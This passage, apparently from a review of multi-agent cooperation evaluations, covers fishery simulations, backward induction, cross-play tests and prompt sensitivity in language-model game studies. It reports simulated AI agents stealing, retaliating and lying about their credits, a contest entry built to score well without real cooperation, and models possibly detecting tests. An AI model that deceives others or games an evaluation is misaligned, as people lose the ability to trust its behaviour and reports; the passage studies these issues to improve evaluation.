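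### GovSim's twelve months

The lake comes from GovSim, a simulation in which agents built on language models manage a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with three scenarios that use the same arithmetic: a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river. Each month the five agents choose their harvests privately, learn what everyone took, and then talk. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 months.

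Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models of the time, with five runs per scenario, and counted the share of runs that lasted all 12 months. The share was 53.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 46.7 for Claude 3 Opus, 40 for GPT-4-turbo, 20 for Qwen-110B and 6.7 for GPT-4. Most of the other models never lasted 12 months and typically emptied the resource in the first month. A longer run would have changed nothing for those models, but the 12-month limit matters for the runs that count as successes.

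In a hypothetical run, five agents each catch 10 tons a month for eleven months and 20 tons in the twelfth. The lake is now empty, but the run counts as a full survival because there were still fish when month twelve began. Each agent has caught 130 tons, and the efficiency score is 100 per cent, the maximum. The final month's overfishing shows up only in over-usage, the share of harvests above the sustainable amount. That is 5 harvests in 60, or 8 per cent, which is lower than GPT-4o's average of 10.8 per cent.

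Piatti and colleagues also told the agents, in one sentence added to their memory, that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Average survival rose by 4 months. The stated amount is the sustainable limit, so the models no longer had to calculate it, and the longer survival may not mean that they became more considerate.

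A replication suggests that the arithmetic mattered. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per set-up, and the same models passed and failed as before. With the extra sentence, GPT-3.5 survived 12 months instead of 1. GPT-4o survived even without it by catching only 71 tons per agent out of a possible 120. With the sentence, it caught 116 tons and still never exceeded the limit. A purely moral appeal to think of the others would be unlikely to make an agent catch 60 per cent more fish.

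Much of the later work keeps the 12-month limit, including *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of prompting five copies of a Qwen model that could not talk to one another. One prompt, which makes agents reject choices based on arbitrary conventions, kept the fishery going for an average of 84 per cent of the twelve months. But the average stock declined under this prompt and five others, and levelled off only under the method Yuan and colleagues propose. If the stock is still falling, surviving twelve months is weak evidence that the fishery would last longer.

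*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) includes a scenario that a group can survive only because the run ends. Each of five agents needs 7 units a round from a lake, or 35 in total, and drops out if its savings can't cover a shortfall. The lake's capacity declines to 65, which allows a sustainable harvest of only 32.5. The surplus from the early rounds is just enough to cover the gap over the run's twelve rounds. Among groups without the power to make rules, 5 per cent finished with every agent fed. If such a group continued with a full lake, no savings and a capacity that stayed at 65, taking 35 a round would leave the lake at 60, then 50, then 30 after regrowth. An agent would go hungry in the fourth extra round.

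### How much must the future count?

Episode length matters because agents that expect to meet again can lose future cooperation by defecting. The simplest way to calculate this loss is to pair an agent with a grim-trigger player, which cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects forever.

With the standard payoffs and a discount factor γ, an agent that always cooperates earns

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

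An agent that defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, which means γ ≥ 0.5. Two grim-trigger players with a discount factor of at least 0.5 are therefore in equilibrium, even if neither gives any weight to the other's payoff. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

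A chance that the game will end works like discounting. If another round follows with probability p, an agent with discount factor γ should weigh the next round by γp, so the condition becomes γp ≥ 0.5. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.6 meets this condition in an endless game, but not if each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, because 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Evaluators therefore need to know both γ and p before they interpret a failure to cooperate.

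*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a random end for this reason. After each round, a biased coin flip determines whether the players meet again. Its Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give the same threshold of one half. The models consistently defected in the one-shot versions of the four dilemmas, so the prospect of further rounds probably explains any cooperation in the repeated game.

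The grim-trigger example also shows how a short observation period can make defection look better than it is. Over the first three rounds, the defector's running total is 5, 6, 7, and the cooperator's is 3, 6, 9. The defector is ahead after one round, they are tied after two, and the cooperator leads from the third round on.

Discounting has a more direct effect in the lake. A ton that the group leaves to breed becomes two tons next month, so the group gains by waiting if its discount factor is above 0.5. If five agents share those two tons equally, a single agent that leaves a ton gets back only 0.4 tons, so it loses by waiting whatever its discount factor, unless its restraint affects what the others do.

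### A known last round

All of this changes if the agents know which round is last. In the last round nobody can retaliate, so a selfish player defects. Both players can foresee this, so they also defect in the second-to-last round, because cooperating then won't make the other player cooperate in the last. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

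*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives the proof for a repeated donation game. The last donor saves the cost c by refusing to help. When all later donors are certain to refuse, an earlier donor's choice has no effect on what follows, so that donor also compares only −c for helping with 0 for refusing. Universal defection is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only set of plans that no player would want to change at any point in the game. This holds for any finite number of rounds and however patient the players are.

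Learners usually discover that defection pays in the last round first, then work backwards to earlier rounds. Suppose two grim-trigger players each earn 30 points in a ten-round game. One of them can earn 32 by defecting in round ten. If both do so, each gets 28, and either can then get 30 by defecting from round nine onward. At each step, the first player to defect a round earlier gains 2 points, but once the other follows, both have 2 fewer than before the step. After ten steps, they defect in every round and earn 10 each.

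If the learners need 1,000 episodes for each step, an evaluator who stops training after 3,000 sees them cooperate in the first seven rounds and reports 70 per cent cooperation. After 10,000 episodes the figure would be zero, with the same agents, payoffs and game length.

People show a similar drift. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by Selten and Stoecker (1986) and Embrey and colleagues (2018) for the finding that people tend to stop cooperating as the end of a game approaches, and they describe the first defection as moving to earlier rounds with repeated play. They propose a test for the same pattern in language models. Five agents play ten-round matches in pairs over many episodes, and the evaluator records the round in which each agent first defects. If that round gets earlier from episode to episode, cooperation is unravelling.

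The measure is good for any learning agent, but a flat result needs careful interpretation. Between episodes, the agents in this design see only anonymous counts of past cooperation and defection. If those counts are totals over whole matches, they don't show that the defections came at the end, which an agent would have to notice to defect a round earlier.

Learning curves can also reverse for reasons unrelated to a last round. In Perolat and colleagues' study, apple-gathering agents did well while they were unskilled but depleted the orchard once they became skilled. In both cases, stopping training early makes the reported results look better.

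### Ten rounds, announced

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, shows what a round-by-round record can add. He had 25 language models play a large set of games, and told them how many rounds there would be. The table gives cooperation in the ten-round cooperation games:

| Model | Round 1 | Up to round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
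| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | above 54% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | declining | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

If the evaluator had watched only the first nine of the ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro would have seemed to cooperate fairly reliably. For comparison, people typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games.

Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 values cooperation in itself, since it still cooperates when nobody can punish defection, but he allows that the model may simply not be applying backward induction. His figures suggest a third possibility. The model cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent had defected. A player that followed those two rates and ignored the round number would cooperate in 57 per cent of last rounds if 59 per cent of its opponents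 had cooperated in round nine. Some of the opponents were programs that defect, so the fall from nearly 100 per cent may be ordinary retaliation, and the remaining cooperation may be ordinary reciprocity. The frontier models also played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

A simple and useful follow-up would be to announce twelve rounds instead of ten. If the collapse in a model's cooperation moves to round twelve, the model is responding to the announced end. If a model cooperates just as much in the last round whatever the announced length, it either doesn't reason about the end or doesn't act on that reasoning.

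In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the more capable of the models tested played differently when the prompt described a finite game instead of an open-ended one, but its cooperation did not drop in the last round. The study concludes that the model recognises the type of game without reasoning backwards from its last round. Such an agent passes an end-game test because it can't reason this way, so a more capable successor may fail.

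### What did the agents believe about the end?

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* shows how much the interpretation of cooperation depends on what the agents know about the game's length. The first version of this 2026 study described a game that varied between 7 and 15 rounds, with players knowing the upper limit. In the code, every game lasted exactly 15 rounds and the prompt gave only the current round number. The models cooperated at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15. These rates would be a striking departure from selfish play if the players knew when the game would end and could use backward induction. The corrected version points out that this comparison doesn't apply, because conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when players don't know the end and expect the game to continue.

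Several studies now hide from the agents when the game will end. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tells two agents that their game has an unknown number of periods and stops it after ten. In each period either agent may attack, which ends the game. If the chance of an attack were 5 per cent per period, 60 per cent of games would still be peaceful after ten periods, but only 8 per cent after fifty. The share of peaceful games is hard to interpret without the number of periods, so the chance of an attack per period is the better figure to report.

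Leaving the game's length out of the prompt also affects the results. In the market games of *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that had no information about the number of rounds acted as if they switched at random between short-sighted and long-term play, in ways that depended heavily on the model. The results then partly reflect what the model guessed about the game. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the model gets somewhat more information. It is told that there is a good chance of another round, although the game in fact lasts thirty rounds.

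The cleaner method is to state a continuation probability and keep to it. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tells its agents that another round will follow with a probability of 99 per cent, and caps games at 500 rounds. Games last about 100 rounds on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 reach the cap, so the agents' beliefs are almost exactly right. To isolate the effect of a known end, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) matches random-length games with fixed-length games that have the same expected number of rounds. For example, a continuation probability of 0.9 would be matched with a fixed game of ten rounds. If agents cooperate in the random-length games but not in the fixed-length ones, the uncertain end accounts for the difference.

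Prompts can change how far ahead an agent looks, even when the game stays the same. Jung and colleagues found that several reasoning models cooperated more, and more conditionally, after a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff across rounds. Without the reminder, an evaluator would have mistaken short-sightedness for an inability to reciprocate.

### How much longer?

The evaluator can work out a minimum observation period from how long the slowest profitable defection in the environment takes to benefit the defector and how long the damage takes to show. In the lake, the slowest steady overuse takes six months to exhaust the stock. Since agents may start overusing it late, the run should continue for at least six months after any change in their behaviour, and the report should include the stock at the end. A group that begins to take one extra ton in month eight passes a 12-month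 survival test but has only 38 tons left for month thirteen.

Tests of behaviour that takes time to settle may need to run much longer. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) acknowledges that its ten-round games may be too short for reputations or forgiving strategies to develop. It cites research on people in which experiments of under 25 rounds mostly captured the learning phase, and proposes games of more than 100 rounds.

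Testing a frozen policy for longer shows what it does later in an episode, but only further training shows how the policy changes. To test for unravelling, the evaluator lets the agents keep learning in games with a known end and plots the round of the first defection against the number of episodes. A flat line is good evidence against unravelling if cooperation has unravelled in a control group of selfish learners over the same period. Without that control, it may only mean that the agents are learning slowly.

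Results should give cooperation by round, because an average hides when agents defect. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth has the same 90 per cent cooperation rate as one that defects at random one time in ten. If each then plays a stranger for a single round, knowing it is the only one, the first may never cooperate, while the second still cooperates nine times in ten. Late-defection tests such as Pant and Yu's measure whether the environment rewards defecting near the end, not whether a trained agent would do it.

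How much a finite test can rule out depends on what the policy can observe. If two frozen, deterministic policies observe only the last round's moves and cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation, they will go on cooperating for ever, because their observations will never change. If a policy is stochastic but can't tell early rounds from late ones, the evaluator can at least limit how often it is likely to defect. For example, an agent that defects 1 per cent of the time has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 rounds without a defection.

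A finite test cannot establish that an agent will keep cooperating if the agent sees the round number, remembers the whole history or keeps learning. For any test of n rounds, some policy cooperates throughout and defects in the next round. Hiding the round number during the test removes one cue, but the agent may find another, such as a falling resource stock or a partner that has begun to defect. A claim about such an agent should state how long the agent cooperated, what it knew about when the interaction would end, and whether it was still learning.

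## Does the cooperation survive a change of partner?

Agents that keep cooperating through a long test may do so only with the partners they trained with. Over thousands of episodes, agents that learn together adjust to each other's habits. Each may learn a strategy that also works with new partners, or the group may settle on a convention that works only among its members, like driving on the left. Testing agents with their original partners can't distinguish these cases. Self-play can't either, because an agent's copy always follows the same convention. Evaluators can distinguish them by rematching, which means testing agents with partners from other training runs.

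### Two harbours

In a hypothetical harbour, a north crew and a south crew each choose daily between a rich fishing bank and a poor one. A crew alone on the rich bank catches 6 fish a day, and a crew alone on the poor bank catches 2. If both go to the rich bank, their nets tangle and they catch nothing. If both go to the poor bank, they catch 1 each. Every morning a lamp shows red or green with equal probability.

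The crews have learned to use the lamp's colour to decide who takes the rich bank: the north crew on red days and the south crew on green days. Together they catch 8 fish every day, the most they can, and each averages 4. In a second harbour, with the same banks and kind of lamp, the crews have learned the opposite rule and do just as well.

If the harbours exchange their south crews, both crews in each harbour head for the rich bank on days of one colour and catch nothing. On days of the other colour, both give way and catch 1 each. The average total catch falls from 8 to 1, although every crew still gives way on half the days, as it did before the exchange. Giving way before the exchange was not a sacrifice, since a crew that broke the rule would have caught 0 instead of 2.

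Conventions can also sustain cooperation in a true dilemma. Suppose agents in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma use their first two moves as a password. Agents from one training run cooperate and then defect, while agents from another defect and then cooperate. Each agent cooperates for the remaining eight rounds if its partner used the same opening, and defects otherwise. Two agents from the same run earn 28 each. Two from different runs earn 13 each, 5 from the opening and 8 from the remaining rounds. Someone who saw only the game between agents from different runs would probably take both for defectors.

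### The cross-play matrix

To look for such conventions, an evaluator can repeat a training run several times with different random seeds, then let the first player from each run play with the second player from every run. The joint returns form a cross-play matrix. For the two harbours it is:

| | South crew from harbour 1 | South crew from harbour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North crew from harbour 1 | 8 | 1 |
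| North crew from harbour 2 | 1 | 8 |

Pairs that trained together are on the diagonal. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this kind of matrix as a measure of "joint policy correlation", the degree to which policies depend on having learned together. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average off it, the proportional loss is

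loss = (D − O)/D

The loss is (8 − 1)/8 = 87.5 per cent for the harbours and (56 − 26)/56 = 54 per cent for the agents with passwords.

Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents with separate networks in small grid games, and averaged 100 episodes for each cell of the matrix:

| Game | Joint return, trained together | Joint return, trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
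| Laser Tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering, without tagging | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

In Laser Tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. The agent that was hit restarts elsewhere but loses no points. Neither agent has to give up points for its partner, so the large drops in score with new partners probably occur because the agents' habits no longer fit together, not because the agents are reluctant to cooperate.

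A small loss can also be misleading, because the game may not require coordination. Lanctot and colleagues presume this of both Gathering, where the agents in this version only collect apples, and Pathfind, where both agents earn a point when both reach their destinations. Unconditional defectors would also show no loss, because they earn 1 a round with one another whichever run they come from. The evaluator should therefore report the returns as well as the loss.

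Averaging can also hide the pattern. If three of five harbours had learned one rule and two the other, 8 of the 20 possible exchanges would match crews with the same rule and 12 would not. The average catch after an exchange would be 3.8, a loss of 52.5 per cent. The average would be about the same if every exchange roughly halved the catch. The full matrix shows whether the crews have learned two incompatible conventions or a skill that partly works with everyone.

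Lanctot and colleagues also trained agents against mixtures of partner policies instead of a single partner. The loss on the two Laser Tag maps fell to 5.5 and 15.0 per cent. Compared with agents trained against a single partner, these agents earned slightly less with their training partners (28.20 and 18.72) but much more with new partners (26.63 and 15.90).

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presented a test suite of about 85 scenarios that made unfamiliar partners part of a standard evaluation. Its successor, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), warns that without such tests, researchers may mistake agents' overfitting to one another for progress.

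Each scenario combines a substrate (the map and its rules) with a background population of agents that the designers prepared in advance. The agents under test, called the focal population, may train on the substrate but never meet the background population before the test. A drop in their score is therefore more likely to come from the new partners than from the substrate. Focal agents can be residents (the majority) or visitors (the minority).

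The score is the average return of the focal agents, so exploiting others can raise it. Suppose five agents each play one round of the standard dilemma with every other, and the background agents always cooperate. A single visitor earns 20 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Four residents with one background agent earn 8 each if they all defect and 12 each if they all cooperate. Defecting therefore raises the score for a visitor but lowers it for residents, so an evaluator needs both results and should also record what the background agents earn.

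A paper can also use Melting Pot's games without testing agents with new partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports results on four of the games, but leaves out the test scenarios and gives each agent the sum of all agents' rewards. It states that it is studying cooperative performance and not social generalisation, but a reader who knows only the suite's name could easily assume that the agents were tested with unfamiliar partners.

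A 2023 contest based on Melting Pot had 23 teams, whose final entries faced 51 held-out scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results using labels for the social abilities each scenario demanded. The leading entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that demanded no such abilities, and some lower-ranked entries seemed better at cooperating. According to the organisers, the winner used hard-coded policies tailored to particular substrates.

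Tešić and colleagues suggest that at least one leading team may have optimised for situations where cooperation brought little advantage. Their analysis depends on the labels, which they think need refining. Still, it shows why a good test needs both new partners and a scenario in which agents benefit from cooperating.

### The same idea with language models

The 2024 Concordia contest applied this format to language models. Agents interacted in written scenes, such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike or negotiating an alliance between villages. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results for 25 teams in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. All teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the surrounding code for functions such as memory and planning.

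On 14 held-out scenarios, the average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several entrants said their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues note that this may indicate overfitting to the development scenarios. The final phase also changed the settings and the number of players, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to new partners alone. The model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, so the low scores also partly reflect the limits of a small model from 2024.

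### Learning with a mixed pool

Agents trained with one partner may learn habits that suit only that partner. Training with many kinds of partners might teach them to work out which kind they are facing. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1.

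Each learning agent had a network that could use the whole history of the game. It played half its games with another learner and half with a randomly generated player. A random player had five fixed probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

Weis and colleagues trained agents in the mixed pool using two learning algorithms and ten random seeds, and both algorithms reached cooperation. Agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only with another learner, or when they trained in the mixed pool but received a label identifying each partner.

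The proposed explanation has three steps, and Weis and colleagues tested each separately. An agent trained only with random players learned to adapt to its partner during a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned extortion. An extortioner cooperates often enough that its partner gains by cooperating, but defects often enough to take the larger share.

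For example, suppose an extortioner cooperates 80 per cent of the time after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 and gains an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the next round. A partner that always cooperates earns an average of 0.6 a round, and the extortioner earns 1.2.

In the third step, two trained extortioners played each other and kept learning. Each had a reason to cooperate more, because its partner's cooperation depended on its own. The pairs moved towards mutual cooperation, but with A2C, one of the two algorithms, some later fell back into defection. The labels in the mixed pool may have prevented cooperation by removing the need to adapt during play, since an agent that doesn't adapt can't be drawn into cooperating.

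These experiments are good evidence that the training pool matters. They are weaker evidence on whether the finished cooperators could cooperate with strangers, because the partner tests used fixed strategies and the frozen agent from the first step, not cooperators from different seeds.

Agents trained in this pool have an incentive to develop something like a password for recognising other learners, because defecting against most random players earns a higher reward. If a random player's reply depended only on the agent's last move, cooperating would earn more only if it raised the chance of a cooperative reply by more than 50 percentage points, which happens for one random player in eight. Weis and colleagues observed that agents defected often once they had identified a partner as a random player unlike tit-for-tat. To cooperate with other learners, an agent has to recognise them by how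 they play, and learners from different runs may have come to rely on different cues.

On the other hand, practice with random players may make the agents good at inferring how any new partner will behave. Pairing agents from different runs would show whether it does, without further training. Ten seeds give 90 such pairings.

### One quarrel in a mixed society

Language models bring habits from their general training, so they may behave differently among copies of themselves than among other models. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town built by their company, Emergence AI, where ten agents live for 15 days. The agents vote on laws and need credits to stay alive. They can also punch each other, steal and set buildings on fire, though their instructions call these three acts illegal.

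The paper reports five worlds, four that each contained copies of a single model and a fifth that mixed all four models. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 world, there were no punches, thefts or arson, and all ten agents survived. In the mixed world, Claude-based agents made one threat and committed two thefts.

The change is less dramatic than it sounds, because only one of the two Claude-based agents in the mixed world committed any offences. That agent, Kade, committed three in 4,122 actions, all against Flora, a Gemini-based agent that had burned down Kade's home twice. The other, Lovely, committed none. Akkil and colleagues call the change "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct partly follows the norms of the population around it.

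Retaliation is a simpler explanation. Nobody burned Kade's home in the all-Claude world, so a policy of punishing serious harm would have left no trace there, just as two tit-for-tat players never show that they would retaliate. To separate the explanations, an evaluator could put a scripted arsonist in an all-Claude world on the first day. If its victims steal from it at once, they didn't need to pick up the habit from others. The evaluator could also set up a world where the other agents rob each other but leave the Claude-based agents alone. Theft by a Claude-based agent in that world would be better evidence of drift.

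The small number of worlds also limits the conclusions. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times but report one representative run of each. They say the general outcomes were consistent but specific numbers varied, so the count of three acts by one agent may have differed in the other runs. Ten agents in one town are not ten independent observations, because they share its history. A single mixed world in which a Claude-based agent stole is statistically compatible with such theft occurring in anywhere from about one in forty mixed worlds to all of them.

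Chance could also explain Kade's clean record in the all-Claude world. Kade took 1,826 actions there, and at its mixed-world rate of offending, it would have had a 26 per cent chance of committing no offence. The other nine agents also committed none, which makes a real difference between the two worlds more plausible. But Kade's three offences in the mixed world belong to one quarrel, so they are closer to one event than to three.

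The all-Claude world had the most verified deception of the five worlds, with 18 cases, mostly agents that begged for credits while claiming to have none. The mixed world had 12 verified deceptions, none by a Claude-based agent, so on this measure Claude-based agents did better there than among themselves.

Agents built on Grok 4.1 Fast showed a larger change in the same direction, breaking rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions among themselves and 0.4 per cent in the mixed world. This comparison has its own weakness, because the all-Grok world had ten agents with ten different roles and died out within days, while the mixed world had three Grok-based agents. Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations, not causal claims. Their recommendation to test models in mixed populations is sensible, though it favours the company's platform. Repeating the mixed world many times, with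 models and roles assigned at random, would give much better evidence.

### Would they cooperate if they understood each other?

Someone who builds such agents could fairly object that an agent's failure with unfamiliar partners doesn't show whether it is willing to cooperate, because a cross-play matrix records that a pair failed but not why. The exchanged harbour crews, for example, were as willing to give way as before but misread the lamp.

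An evaluator who knows the signal can translate it and change nothing else. In the harbour, the evaluator reverses the lamp's colours for the visiting south crew only. The catch returns to 8, so the problem was coordination. If the south crew had wanted the rich bank every day, reversing the colours would have made no difference. For the agents with passwords, a program can show each agent the opening it expects. They then cooperate in the last eight rounds and earn 29 each. Because the policies are frozen, the agents can't have learned to cooperate during the test.

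Often the evaluator can't identify the signal, for example when networks respond to images or models exchange long messages. Two simpler tests can help separate the temptation to defect from the need to coordinate. In the first, the agent meets a scripted stranger that cooperates in every round, so it is tempted to defect but doesn't need to coordinate. In the second, two strangers repeatedly choose between two berths, and both earn 3 if they choose the same one and nothing otherwise, so they need to coordinate but have no temptation to defect.

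| With a stranger that always cooperates | When strangers must choose the same berth | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Fails | Coordination |
| Defects | Succeeds | Willingness |
| Defects | Fails | Possibly both |
| Cooperates | Succeeds | Something that appears only when both demands combine, such as distrust |

Both tests need a control with familiar partners. If an agent also exploits a familiar partner that always cooperates, it isn't treating strangers any worse. An agent may not understand the task if it can't match berths with familiar partners either. Language models can usually play such games from a description, but other agents may first need training in the berth game with their usual partners.

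The choice of strangers also matters, because agents from different seeds of one program may share conventions that agents trained by another method would not. The same problem arises when evaluators rematch pricing programs to see whether they keep prices high only with their training partners. A good set of strangers therefore includes agents from other algorithms, a scripted conditional cooperator, and a scripted defector to expose agents that cooperate unconditionally.

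## What else can mislead when the agents are language models?

Before its first game, a language model has already been trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma and trained to be helpful. It learns everything about the game from a written prompt, and it may detect that it is being tested. Each of these can lead it to cooperate for reasons that have little to do with the game's incentives.

### How the findings changed

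In studies from 2023 and 2024, language models often appeared cooperative. "Nicer than humans", by Fontana and colleagues, reported that models forgave defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma more readily than people do. Lorè and Heydari had warned in 2023 that the story used to present a game could affect a model's choices.

Newer models behave differently when they play a dilemma only once. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the older GPT-4o. Every model met every other model and itself, three times per match-up. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, they played three other games:

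- The public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
- In a trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while the receiver decides whether to share the returns.
- In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. The cheaper seller earns its price plus 2, and the other earns that same price minus 2.

The five newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about a fifth of the time in the public goods game and about half the time in the other games. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator loses 1 and gives its partner 2. If one model in six cooperates half the time and the others never do, players earn 1 + 0.5/6 = 1.083 on average. The measured average was 1.097, so GPT-4o accounts for nearly all the cooperation. In some games it worked out that one action was dominant but still randomised to "stay unpredictable", which doesn't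 suggest that it cooperated out of kindness.

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Under repetition, the same players meet again. The prompt states an 80 per cent chance of another round, but every game runs for 15 rounds, and the averages give later rounds less weight to match that chance. Under reputation, partners change every round, but players see a new partner's past moves. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, and a contract sets payments that depend on the players' moves. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

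The table shows how far average payoffs moved from universal defection (0 per cent) towards universal cooperation (100 per cent):

| Added rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
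| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Repetition lost much of its effect when partners changed, even though players could see a new partner's record. Contracts worked best because they can make cooperating the higher-scoring choice. Suppose a contract requires each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma to give 2 points to a partner who cooperates. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. Cooperation under such a contract is evidence that the contract works, not that the models are disposed to cooperate.

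Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Average payoffs rose to 99–100 per cent under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2 per cent without any added rule.

The models may have defected in one-shot games because the prompt told each of them to maximise its own total points. A model that defects in such a game is following that instruction correctly. An evaluator could test how the models behave without the instruction by removing it or replacing it with an ordinary request from a client.

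### Games the model has read about

Many texts explain the Prisoner's Dilemma and recommend tit-for-tat when the game is repeated. A model that recognises the game can give the textbook answer without reasoning from the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out the games' names and calling the actions A0 and A1. Even so, a sample answer from Gemini 3 Flash lists the four payoffs and then calls the game "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma".

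Results on famous games can therefore overstate a model's skill. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated unfamiliar zero-sum games. A model that recognised well-known games solved 34 per cent of these new games with two actions per player, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five. This is only indirect evidence about social dilemmas, because a zero-sum game may require a player to mix actions in exact proportions, whereas a player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma only has to notice that one action always earns more.

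*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that models reason. It argues that games against rival models produce situations that no training text contains, that models have distinct styles of play, and that their written explanations adapt to the opponent. Novel situations are weak evidence, since a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat gives an answer for any sequence of moves. Distinct styles could come from differences in training. The explanations are somewhat better evidence, especially where a model estimates how likely its opponent is to cooperate, although they may not describe what determined the move.

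Familiarity with a game can't explain all of CoopEval's results. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do best in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is simple or common in training text. But when the games were repeated, the models cooperated more in the trust game, which, as far as the team knows, nobody had tried on AI agents in this form.

An evaluator can test whether a model is relying on recognising the game by disguising it. Multiplying CoopEval's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 by seven and adding four gives 25, 18, 11 and 4 without changing the incentives. The evaluator can also add a third action that is always worse than defecting, and present the game as a problem about two depots that share a road. If the model's choices change, it may have relied on recognising the game, or it may be making mistakes with the new numbers. Testing the model on an equally disguised game in which cooperating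 is best for everyone helps to distinguish these explanations, because a model that defects there is probably making mistakes.

### The same payoffs in other words

Disguising the payoffs can itself affect a model's behaviour. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), multiplying all payoffs by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, changed how often five models cooperated. The size of the effect depended on the language of the prompt, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the objective differently, so language may not be the only cause. An evaluator should try several disguises before concluding that a model relied on recognising the game.

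A prompt's format can matter as much as its content. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, 30 times per condition. They told the model that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, and presented this description as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, but shifted another model's rate by only 1 point.

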